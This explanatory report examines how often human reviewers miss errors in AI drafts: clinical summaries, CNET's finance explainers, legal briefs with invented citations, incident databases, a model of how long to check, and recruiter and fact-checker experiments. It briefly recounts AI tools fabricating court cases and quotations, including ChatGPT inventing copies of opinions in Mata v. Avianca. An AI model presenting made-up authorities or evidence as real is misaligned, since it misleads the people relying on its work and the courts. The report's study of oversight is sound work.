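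*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that counted such errors in a pediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either discharge papers that staff assembled from ordinary templates or papers that a language model drafted for a clinician to edit. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

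| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Caught by clinicians | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Clinicians who have just examined a child are well placed to notice an invented finding. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it puts a plausible medical phrase where the reader expects one. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong phrase but not thought it worth correcting. Reviewers of the final records rated none of the discrepancies as seriously consequential. But the trial included only 58 AI drafts, so it could by chance have contained no serious errors even if they occur in one document out of twenty.

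This trial avoids two weaknesses of Biro and colleagues' study, because the patients were real and the model made the errors itself. The errors were again common, at about three for every four drafts. Edits were again a poor sign of a thorough review, since clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts and still missed most of the wrong expansions.

Omissions may be harder to catch in visit notes than in replies to patients. A reply appears next to a short message, so the reader can compare the two in a minute. The source for a visit note is a whole conversation, which the clinician may have to remember. Nothing in the note shows what it leaves out, as Sorin and Klang observe in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026). If a patient mentions being short of breath and the note omits it, the next clinician may never know. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians working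 without software help found only 50.4% of the omissions in AI-written medical summaries, even though they had the source text.

Miss rates for notes also depend on what counts as an error. Biro and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors they had chosen in advance. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes by having two AI models try to refute each suspected error. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on the standard applied. When they changed only the instructions to the reviewing model, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that broadened its definition of an error between two audits could therefore report a much higher miss rate, even if its clinicians reviewed notes as well as before.

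## Errors that passed review at CNET and in court filings

In the experiments and trials described so far, researchers either planted the errors or searched the material for them. In ordinary work, an error that gets past the reviewer becomes known only if somebody later notices it and complains. That happened with a set of finance articles in 2023 and a legal brief in 2025, and both cases are publicly documented in detail. It appears that the editors read the articles but missed the errors, and that the lawyers never looked up the sources cited in their brief.

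### The compound-interest article

In November 2022, the technology news site CNET began using AI software to draft short explainers about personal finance. Editors wrote an outline for each story, then expanded and edited the software's draft. The following January, CNET said it had published 77 of these stories, about 1% of everything on the site in that period. The editor in chief, Connie Guglielmo, had told readers that an editor "with topical expertise" checked the facts in every one.

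One of the stories she pointed to explained compound interest. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) identified three errors in it, and CNET then issued a correction listing five. Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* reproduces the correction in full. The most widely quoted error was the claim that if you deposit $10,000 in an account paying 3% a year, "you'll earn $10,300 at the end of the first year". The saver would earn $300, and $10,300 is the balance, including the deposit.

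The mistake in this sentence is the word "earn". The article's own formula gives the balance, so an editor who checked the sum with a calculator would have multiplied 10,000 by 1.03, got the printed figure of 10,300, and might well have approved the sentence. An editor could have caught the mistake just by reading, because nobody more than doubles their money in a year at 3%. It somewhat resembles the errors that participants checking emissions figures caught only 31% of the time, in which the number was real but didn't fit the definition.

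A quick calculation would not have exposed the error in the car-loan example either. The article described a borrower paying a flat $1,000 of interest a year on a $25,000 loan at 4%, and 4% of $25,000 is $1,000. But borrowers pay interest only on what they still owe, which shrinks with every payment. Over five years of equal monthly payments, the interest comes to about $2,625 instead of $5,000. An editor would have had to know how car loans work or use a loan calculator to catch this.

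Catching a third error required checking a source. The article said that one-year certificates of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings account, compound only once, at maturity. Futurism found one from Chase that compounds daily and one from Capital One that compounds monthly. A single lookup would have revealed the error, but nothing in the sentence looks odd, so an editor had little reason to check it.

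### What the editors did

After CNET reviewed the other stories, Mia Sato and Emma Roth of The Verge counted corrections on 41 of the 77, as reported by Roush (2023) in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*. Not all of the 41 had wrong facts. Some corrections replaced phrases that were "not entirely original", and CNET described others as fixes to incomplete company names or vague language. Thorbecke notes in *Plagued with errors* that Guglielmo didn't say how many stories were corrected or how many needed substantial changes. The other 36 may also contain errors, since nobody outside CNET appears to have checked the audit.

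The loss of vigilance that Mackworth measured with his clock does not explain the editors' lapses well, although the AI critic Gary Marcus blamed it for them. The editors handled 77 short stories over more than two months and wrote part of the text themselves, while Mackworth's subjects watched a pointer for two hours. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* reports that the site published up to 12 of the stories in one day. Even if one editor had handled all 12 in an eight-hour day, that would have left 40 minutes for each, enough to read a short explainer several times.

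Errors don't seem to have been especially rare either. CNET issued corrections on 41 of the 77 stories. If a typical story had 30 factual statements and errors were independent, about 2.5% of the published statements needed a correction. This rough figure includes the copied and vague phrases, but it describes the text after editing, so the rate in the drafts was probably higher. The compound-interest article alone had five errors.

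Gizmodo's explanation is more plausible. An editor can usually assume that a human writer has tried to get the facts right, and so reads mainly for other things, but has to question every phrase of an AI draft. CNET's editors knew that software had written the drafts, but they may still have read them as if a person had. Experts may also find it harder to notice a slip like "earn", because they know what the sentence was supposed to mean.

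The audit gives some support to the idea that the errors were detectable. CNET's own staff found problems in dozens of stories once they knew there were errors to find, much as radiologists in the laboratory found cancers that their colleagues had missed in the clinic. The comparison is loose, because the auditors may have been different people with more time, and they may have corrected trivial problems that the original editors had noticed and accepted.

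We also have only CNET's word that every editor checked the facts, and an editor can add paragraphs to a draft without checking the existing ones. Physicians in the patient-message experiment edited several faulty drafts and left the errors in. CNET also could not determine whether the editor had failed to use its plagiarism checker properly or the tool had failed to catch the copied sentences. These two failures require different fixes.

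### A brief that nobody checked

The record is much clearer in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, a person who handles part of a case on the court's behalf. He had to decide which internal documents the insurer could withhold as privileged, and asked both sides for short supplemental briefs. The following account comes from the order he issued in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

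The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the policyholder. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to generate an outline and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there worked the material into a ten-page brief without knowing or asking whether AI had produced the research. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations did not appear in the opinions cited for them. The other 18 or so were apparently correct.

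Wilner received the brief around noon on April 14, 2025, and found some of its authorities persuasive enough to look up. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate* by citation or name. He found *National Steel Products*, but it did not contain a long passage that the brief quoted from it. Just after four o'clock, he emailed the lawyers about both problems.

At about six, the lawyers submitted a corrected brief without *Booth* or the false quotation, and an associate wrote that both had been "inadvertently included". Around half a dozen other errors remained. At three minutes each, looking up the other 25 citations would have taken one person 75 minutes, less than the time between Wilner's email and the new brief. The lawyers treated the two reported errors as the only ones, although one invented case is a strong reason to suspect every other citation from the same source.

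Wilner considered this second submission perhaps the worst part of the affair. He struck the briefs and refused the policyholder's requests for documents, though she had done nothing wrong. He also ordered her lawyers' firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 reimbursed the insurer for Wilner's fees for handling the matter and $5,000 went toward the insurer's legal costs. He accepted the lawyers' apologies and didn't penalize any of them individually.

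Adding readers would not have helped unless one of them opened a source. A reviewer who only reads the page has almost no chance of noticing an invented case, so three such reviewers will catch hardly more than one reviewer would. If each of the three instead caught 70% of errors independently, only 2.7% would get past them all. Wilner, an experienced judge, found the false authorities convincing until he searched for them. He also noted that the AI's account of the law was close to correct.

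Each of the several lawyers involved may also have assumed that another had checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers received an outline from a fellow lawyer, and a citation in a lawyer's outline usually means somebody has read the case. They might have checked if they had known that AI had produced the outline. CNET's editors did know they were reviewing AI-generated text and still missed errors, so disclosure alone isn't enough.

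Failing to check a source is usually easier to fix than reading an error without noticing it. An office can make one person responsible for the citations and have them save the passage that supports each one, which leaves a record that somebody opened the source. That record would have done little to help the CNET editor who read "earn $10,300" and saw nothing wrong. Calculating the interest before seeing the draft might have helped more.

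### Whether a case exists and what it supports

*Booth* and *National Steel Products* required different checks. Anyone can search a legal database and find in a minute or two that *Booth* isn't there. *National Steel Products* is a real case with a valid citation, so it passes that test. To find the false quotation, someone has to search the opinion for the quoted words.

Misdescribed cases take even longer to check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches common mistakes with the checks that catch them. A lookup exposes an invented case, but only by reading a real case carefully can a lawyer tell whether it supports the point. Checking whether a later court has overturned the decision requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier rulings. Only a lawyer who knows the client's situation is likely to notice that the brief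 concedes a point unnecessarily.

The corrected brief in *Lacey* shows that a real case may not support the sentence that cites it. The original brief had cited *Booth*, an invented case, for a sentence about how skeptical California courts are of insurers' privilege claims. The lawyers kept the sentence and cited a real Arizona Supreme Court decision instead. Wilner acknowledged that the Arizona court may have relied partly on California law. A checker who confirmed only that the case existed would have approved the citation without considering whether an Arizona ruling is good evidence about California courts.

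A lookup also has to use an independent record. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention to the problem, two lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

A third of the citations in the *Lacey* brief were wrong, so even a small spot check would probably have exposed it. A lawyer who picked five of the 27 at random and compared each thoroughly with the published opinion would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If exactly two of the cases were invented, a lawyer who checked only whether the five existed would have had a 34% chance of finding an invented one. Spot checks are much less effective on better drafts. If only one of the 27 citations had been wrong, the thorough check of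 five would have missed it 81% of the time.

Drafts from newer models may need the slower checks more often. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases in such briefs are real, and software can look up citations in bulk, so people will increasingly spend their checking time reading the opinions. If reading one opinion takes 20 minutes, reading 27 takes nine hours.

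In April 2026 the large Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with AI-generated errors. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a nonexistent case, according to Legal Cheek. Opposing lawyers found the errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Mukunda (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that the firm's lawyers did not follow its policies on AI use and that a secondary review also failed. This could mean that the second reviewers looked up the citations and missed the errors, or that they never looked them up.

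### What 2,334 cases can't tell us

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of such court cases. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* put the count at 1,812 in late July, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334 on November 23, 2026. More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, Hicks reports, while most involve people representing themselves.

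Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court decision found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. Most of this material is false citations, though he also includes other AI-generated arguments. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions he calls a judgment call, and doesn't try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

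The database therefore counts only failures that someone discovered and a court then wrote about. It doesn't include the number of AI-assisted filings, the errors that lawyers corrected before filing, or the errors that no one has noticed, so we can't calculate a miss rate from it. The example below uses invented numbers for two groups of reviewers with the same number of known incidents.

| | Group A | Group B |
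|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a false citation | 1,000 | 200 |
| Drafts corrected before filing | 900 | 0 |
| Faulty briefs filed | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty briefs discovered by the court | 100 | 100 |

Group A catches 90% of its faulty drafts and Group B catches none, but a database of court decisions would contain 100 cases from each group.

Some errors are also more likely to be discovered than others. An opposing lawyer who can't find a cited case can make a simple and damaging point to the judge. Showing that a real case doesn't quite support an argument takes more work, and the other side can dispute it. Invented cases therefore probably make up a larger share of the errors in incident databases than of the errors in court filings, and misdescribed cases a smaller share. In *Lacey*, Wilner identified two problems on his first reading and learned of the rest only because he demanded an explanation.

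The recent decline in cases is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the drop to better models and tools, and he may be right. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully, courts may have stopped writing about every false citation, or errors may have become harder to notice.

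Part of the drop is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, subtracting the last three quarters from the total leaves 1,406 cases decided by the end of March. Mukunda put the size of the database at 1,333 in late April, so Charlotin must have added at least 73 of those cases later. The most recent figures will presumably rise in the same way.

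Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Courts receive far more than 2,334 filings, so false citations may well be rare among them. We can infer little from this about how well reviewers catch false citations, because most filings may never have contained one.

Counts of known cases can't show whether lawyers make these errors less often than people without a lawyer. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of 100 British entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these figures describe only the collection, because comparing error rates would require knowing how many filings each group made. Some of the entries are also only suspected or disputed uses of AI.

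The computing education papers with fabricated references raise similar problems. They presumably went through peer review, but readers can't tell from the printed papers whether the reviewers looked up any references, or how many false ones they removed from other papers.

Calculating an error rate requires counting everything examined. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools designed to retrieve real documents. These rates measure how often the tools make errors, so they don't show what share of those errors lawyers miss.

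## How much checking is worth doing: a model and a test on AI reviewers

Reading all 27 opinions cited in a brief like the one in *Lacey* could take nine hours. That is justified for some filings but not for most office memos, so a reviewer needs a way to decide when to stop. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Lijo works out the best stopping point. His title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo likewise adds the time somebody later spends on a missed error to the time the reviewer spends checking.

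### When another minute pays

Lijo takes his formula for finding errors from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy during the Second World War. It describes someone who looks steadily without learning anything about where the target might be. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k),

where k is the average time it takes to find one. If k is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. The second five minutes add less because the reviewer has often found the error already.

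Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error. Repairing it during the review takes R minutes, while an error that escapes costs somebody c minutes later, so catching one saves c − R minutes. The reviewer's chance of finding an error in the first minute is roughly q/k. That minute is worth spending only if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, which gives a break-even error rate of

q∗ = k/(c − R).

Checking takes more time than it saves when q is below q∗. If q is higher, the reviewer should check for k ln(q/q∗) minutes, after which another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average.

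Lijo's example sets k at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, so an escaped error takes up ten hours. The break-even rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

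As the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the reviewer spends 17 fewer minutes on each draft, but the quality of the finished work doesn't improve. It improves only once the error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking.

The share of errors this reviewer catches falls as errors become rarer, even though the reviewer never gets bored and knows the true error rate. The same happens with the best threshold for flagging a statement.

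The error rate in the table is the share of drafts that contain an error, not the share of statements that are wrong. If 1% of statements are wrong, 39.5% of 50-statement briefs contain at least one error. For fewer than 0.85% of briefs to contain an error, the AI could make only about one error in 5,900 statements.

Five minutes is also too little time to find most of the errors that show up only when a reviewer checks the source. For those, it is simpler to calculate the value of a single lookup. At a 1% error rate, a three-minute lookup has a 1% chance of saving 590 minutes, or 5.9 minutes on average. That is more time than the lookup takes, so every lookup is worth making, and checking the whole brief takes two and a half hours. An office that allows only 24 minutes loses time overall unless a missed error would waste less than about five hours.

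Making errors quicker to find can save time and improve quality. If k falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time at a 10% error rate falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of drafts that go out wrong halves to 0.42%. At a 1% error rate, however, the best checking time rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because the reviewer now catches more errors in the same time.

Two experiments with people support this. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people judged AI answers faster, and no less accurately, when they saw relevant passages from the source. Explanations from a language model also saved time but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited the evidence cut review time by over 25% and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points.

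### The cost of trusting the AI too much

Reviewers decide how long to check a draft based on their estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer thinks only 1% do. The reviewer checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and finds fewer errors to repair, which saves about 12 minutes a draft. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error, ten times as many as before. If each error loses ten hours, the extra errors lose about 46 minutes a draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes a draft, but a manager who only timed the reviewers would see a 12-minute saving.

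More generally, a reviewer who believes the AI is m times as reliable as it is, but still does some checking, loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes a draft. Trusting the AI too little wastes much less time. A reviewer who believed it to be ten times less reliable than it is would lose only 7 minutes a draft.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) find a similar asymmetry in a model of workers who divide limited time among projects. If workers overrate the AI, improving it can lower their total output over some range of capability, because they reduce their own effort too much. If they underrate the AI, improvements still raise total output, but more slowly.

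An office that wants to stop checking needs good evidence that the error rate is below q∗. Suppose it audits n drafts thoroughly and finds no errors. An AI with an error rate of exactly q∗ would produce n clean drafts with probability (1 − q∗)^n, which falls to 5% when n is 352. The office therefore needs 352 clean audits to be 95% confident that it can stop.

Even an AI with half the threshold error rate would pass this test, by producing 352 clean drafts in a row, only 22% of the time. The calculation assumes that auditors find every error. If they catch 70%, the office needs about 500 clean audits. The result applies only to that kind of task, and an office that switches to a new AI would presumably have to start again.

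### What the formula assumes

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, keeps checking after finding an error, and counts the full loss from a missed error, even if somebody else bears it.

The constant 0.85% depends on Koopman's formula. Lijo also tried search curves on which an undiscovered error becomes easier or harder to find over time. With those curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors was no longer constant. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, slightly more errors escape when the AI is better. At a 30% error rate, 0.60% of drafts go out wrong, compared with 0.84% at a 2% error rate.

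The result about over-trust is more robust. If the other assumptions hold, then for any search curve, a reviewer who expects fewer errors checks for the same time or less and lets through at least as many errors.

Lijo keeps k the same at every error rate, but the search experiments suggest that people find rare targets harder to notice. If rarity raised k to 10 minutes, the break-even rate would double to 1.7%, and checking would no longer be worthwhile at a 1% error rate. Some errors also have no finite k for a reader without the source, because someone who doesn't know the cardiology guideline could reread "175 beats a minute" indefinitely without finding the mistake.

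### An AI reviewer with nine figures to check

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not on people. Each draft it reviewed gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending June 30, 2026. The companies' filings were too recent to be in the AI's training data. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped.

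The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. Checking every line therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more at higher rates, but the change was abrupt. In 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% and above, it checked every line in all of them.

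The formula predicts a gradual increase instead, because the first minutes of checking are the most valuable. Partial checks did help in this task. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of errors with one lookup and 48% with three. But the reviewer seems to have compared only checking nothing with checking everything. The loss from that mistake was at most a few minutes per draft.

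The reviewer let no errors through at rates of 10% or more, so the result was nowhere near the constant 0.85%. The search is complete after nine lookups, whereas Koopman's formula describes a search that never ends.

To test over-trust, Lijo had an AI reviewer check 40 drafts twice, once knowing that 30% contained an error and once after being told that the rate was 3%. With the false rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. It missed the errors in nine of the 12 drafts that had one, so 22.5% of all the briefs kept a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the time estimates in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes a draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

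Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. When Lijo ran the same drafts a third time with the 3% rate and this instruction, wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

In these tests, the AI reviewer missed 16 errors, all in reviews where it never opened a line that exposed the error. Whenever it did open such a line, it corrected the figure. This is like ending a visual search too soon, rather than looking at the target and dismissing it. Some human reviewers may also need to do more lookups rather than read more closely, but this experiment can't show how many.

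The evidence has other limits. Lijo tested one reviewer on one kind of task, and the reviewer's instructions stated the costs, which few human reviewers learn. He fixed his hypotheses before the main run but didn't record them with an outside registry. In the test with true error rates, no draft contained an error at the 2% rate and only one did at the 5% rate, so the results can't show how well the reviewer would catch rare errors.

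Claude Haiku 5.5, the AI that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If those briefs count as independent audits, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is less than the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worth doing. The reviewer checked every line of 20 of these drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. At those prices the review wasn't worth doing, but Lijo had to audit the drafts to find that out.

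### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People also adjust their effort to an AI's quality, though not exactly as the formula recommends. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés used data from an international survey that had tested people's math, so he could score each decision. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with AI advice of a stated accuracy. The results below cover the 32 résumés that followed a practice period, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

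| Accuracy of the AI's advice | Time per résumé | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each résumé than those with the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can make people less attentive. But recruiters with the 85% AI worked about as long as those with no AI, so the worse AI may instead have made people work harder. The number of clicks did not differ reliably between the 75% and 85% groups.

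The difference in correct decisions between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The group with the worse AI did better only on a score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and that result was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it. Overruling it lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so they did not need more independence. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in both the percentage and the wording (one performed "very well", the other "well"), and either difference could have affected the recruiters.

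The group with the nearly perfect AI is the hardest to reconcile with the checking formula. These recruiters could have copied its advice in a second or two and been right over 99% of the time. Instead, they spent as long on each résumé as the group with the 85%-accurate AI and got about 15% of the decisions wrong.

### Fact-checkers who saw the AI's confidence

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance.

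In a second stage, new participants saw the AI's estimates for some statements but not for others. With the estimates, they spent about four seconds (8%) less on each statement and consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. Their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often people would have been right using only their own information. Reduced effort lowered this accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false. Most of the effort people saved would have achieved little, so saving it seems sensible.

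They lost more accuracy by being overconfident than by saving effort. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They would have done better to accept the AI's verdict whenever it gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true.

That AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. If people saw its probability estimates but made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Accuracy would rise to 86.7% if people decided only the 13.9% of statements on which they should do at least as well as the AI. These figures assume that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

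Reviewing a brief is usually harder. The fact-checkers could ration their effort because the AI gave a reliable probability for every statement, while a typical brief presents all 50 statements in the same confident tone. GPT-4o was also wrong about a quarter of the time, so the experiment can't show how people would ration their effort when errors are rare.

### A mistake or a sensible response

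Spending less time checking better drafts can be optimal under the formula. It becomes a mistake when the reviewer underestimates the error rate. It can also make sense for the reviewer but harm the organization if someone else bears the consequences of the errors.

Suppose an escaped error takes 600 minutes of the organization's time but only 60 minutes of the reviewer's, spent on apologies and follow-up. With the same k and R, the reviewer's break-even error rate is 5/50, or 10%, compared with 0.85% for the organization. If 5% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who considers only their own time won't check at all, while the organization would want about nine minutes of checking per draft.

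Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyze this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They show that workers with accurate beliefs and no bias can check so little that their employer ends up worse off than before AI was introduced. Workers who are poor at detecting errors are the most likely to do this, because they gain the least from checking. In the model, a slight difference in that ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all.

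Paying people for accuracy is expensive when errors are rare. If checking catches 70% of errors, it raises the share of correct statements by 7 percentage points when 10% of statements are wrong, but by only 0.7 points when 1% are. A bonus for each correct statement would therefore have to be ten times as large at the lower error rate to reward the same work equally. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

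The available experiments with bonuses don't suggest that effort depends only on pay. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy didn't significantly raise people's overall accuracy or make them rely less on the AI when it was wrong. The bonus for checking emissions figures didn't help either, so other causes, such as false confidence, remain possible.

The data often fit more than one explanation. Lijo reanalyzes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and others gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes a task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using the AI was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of work.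 They may have trusted the AI too much, or decided that wrong answers mattered little in an exercise.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling some participants the AI's true error rate and varying the consequences of a mistake for them. An office can start by asking its reviewers how many drafts they think contain an error and what happens to them if they miss one. Reviewers who guess 1% when an audit finds 10% need the correct figure. But telling reviewers the error rate won't make them check more if they already know it and face no consequences for the errors they miss.

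## Planting known errors among the real ones

Besides telling reviewers how often drafts are wrong, an office can plant known errors in the drafts so that reviewers come across errors more often. A reviewer who finds a planted error every few pages has a reason to keep looking, and the share of planted errors that reviewers miss gives some idea of how many real ones they miss. Airports already do this with fake weapons, and in 2026 researchers tested a version of it on people who label medical images.

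### A contest to label blood cells

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether each white blood cell they saw was a blast, the cancerous kind.

A third of the images had known answers. The platform told participants the correct answer after each of these images and ranked participants only on them. Participants got no feedback on the other two-thirds, 20% of which showed blasts. Among the images with known answers, 20% showed blasts for about half the participants and 50% did for the rest.

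On the images without feedback, participants in the 20% version missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. Participants in the 50% version missed fewer blasts but flagged more healthy cells, so their two error rates were much closer. People produce this pattern when they simply become more willing to flag cells. Epping and colleagues don't report sensitivity (d'), and the result doesn't suggest that participants got better at recognizing blasts.

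The 50% version also raised the share of blasts among all the images a participant saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts. An office that plants errors would change both the feedback and the share of errors at once anyway.

About half the participants in each version answered yes or no, and the others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. In the 20% version, individuals missed blasts at about the same rate with either method. The slider helped when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers for each image. The combined yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the blasts, and the averaged probabilities missed far fewer. If five people put the chance of a blast at 40% and four put it at 90%, the vote is five to four against a blast, but the average probability is 62%.

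Epping and colleagues then corrected the probabilities, using the images with known answers. If people's stated probability is p, the corrected probability f satisfies

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β.

Here α makes the answers more or less extreme and β moves them all up or down. In the 20% version, applying the correction to each person separately raised individuals' miss rate to 58% instead of lowering it. The averages of nine people were then much too low. Roughly three quarters of the images that the group gave a probability between about 29% and 43% were blasts.

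A second correction, applied to the averages, moved these images above 50%. The group then missed about 9% of the blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy cells. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, that means 18 misses, compared with 56 for the yes-or-no votes.

This correction changes only how suspicious an image must look to be called a blast. It keeps the images in the same order of suspicion, so it can't make anyone better at telling blasts from healthy cells. The nine people together already separated the cells well. An office with one reviewer per draft would gain much less, since the corrected miss rate was higher when fewer people judged each image. It could still ask the reviewer to mark doubtful statements, and use planted errors to learn how often the reviewer's "probably fine" is wrong.

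### When a majority makes things worse

Many organizations respond to missed errors by adding reviewers and going with the majority. Epping and colleagues warn that this can fail when targets are rare. They reanalyzed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students classified the same kind of cells. The students received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them before each block how common blasts would be. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts.

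Suppose each reviewer independently recognizes a blast with probability p. A majority of three is right if all three recognize it or if exactly two do, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p at 0.489, the chance that a majority of three students catches a blast is 0.117 + 0.367, or 48.4%. The majority misses 51.6% of the blasts, slightly more than one student alone. With seven votes, the miss rate rises to 52.4%. When each reviewer's catch rate is below 50%, adding two more reviewers makes the majority vote slightly worse.

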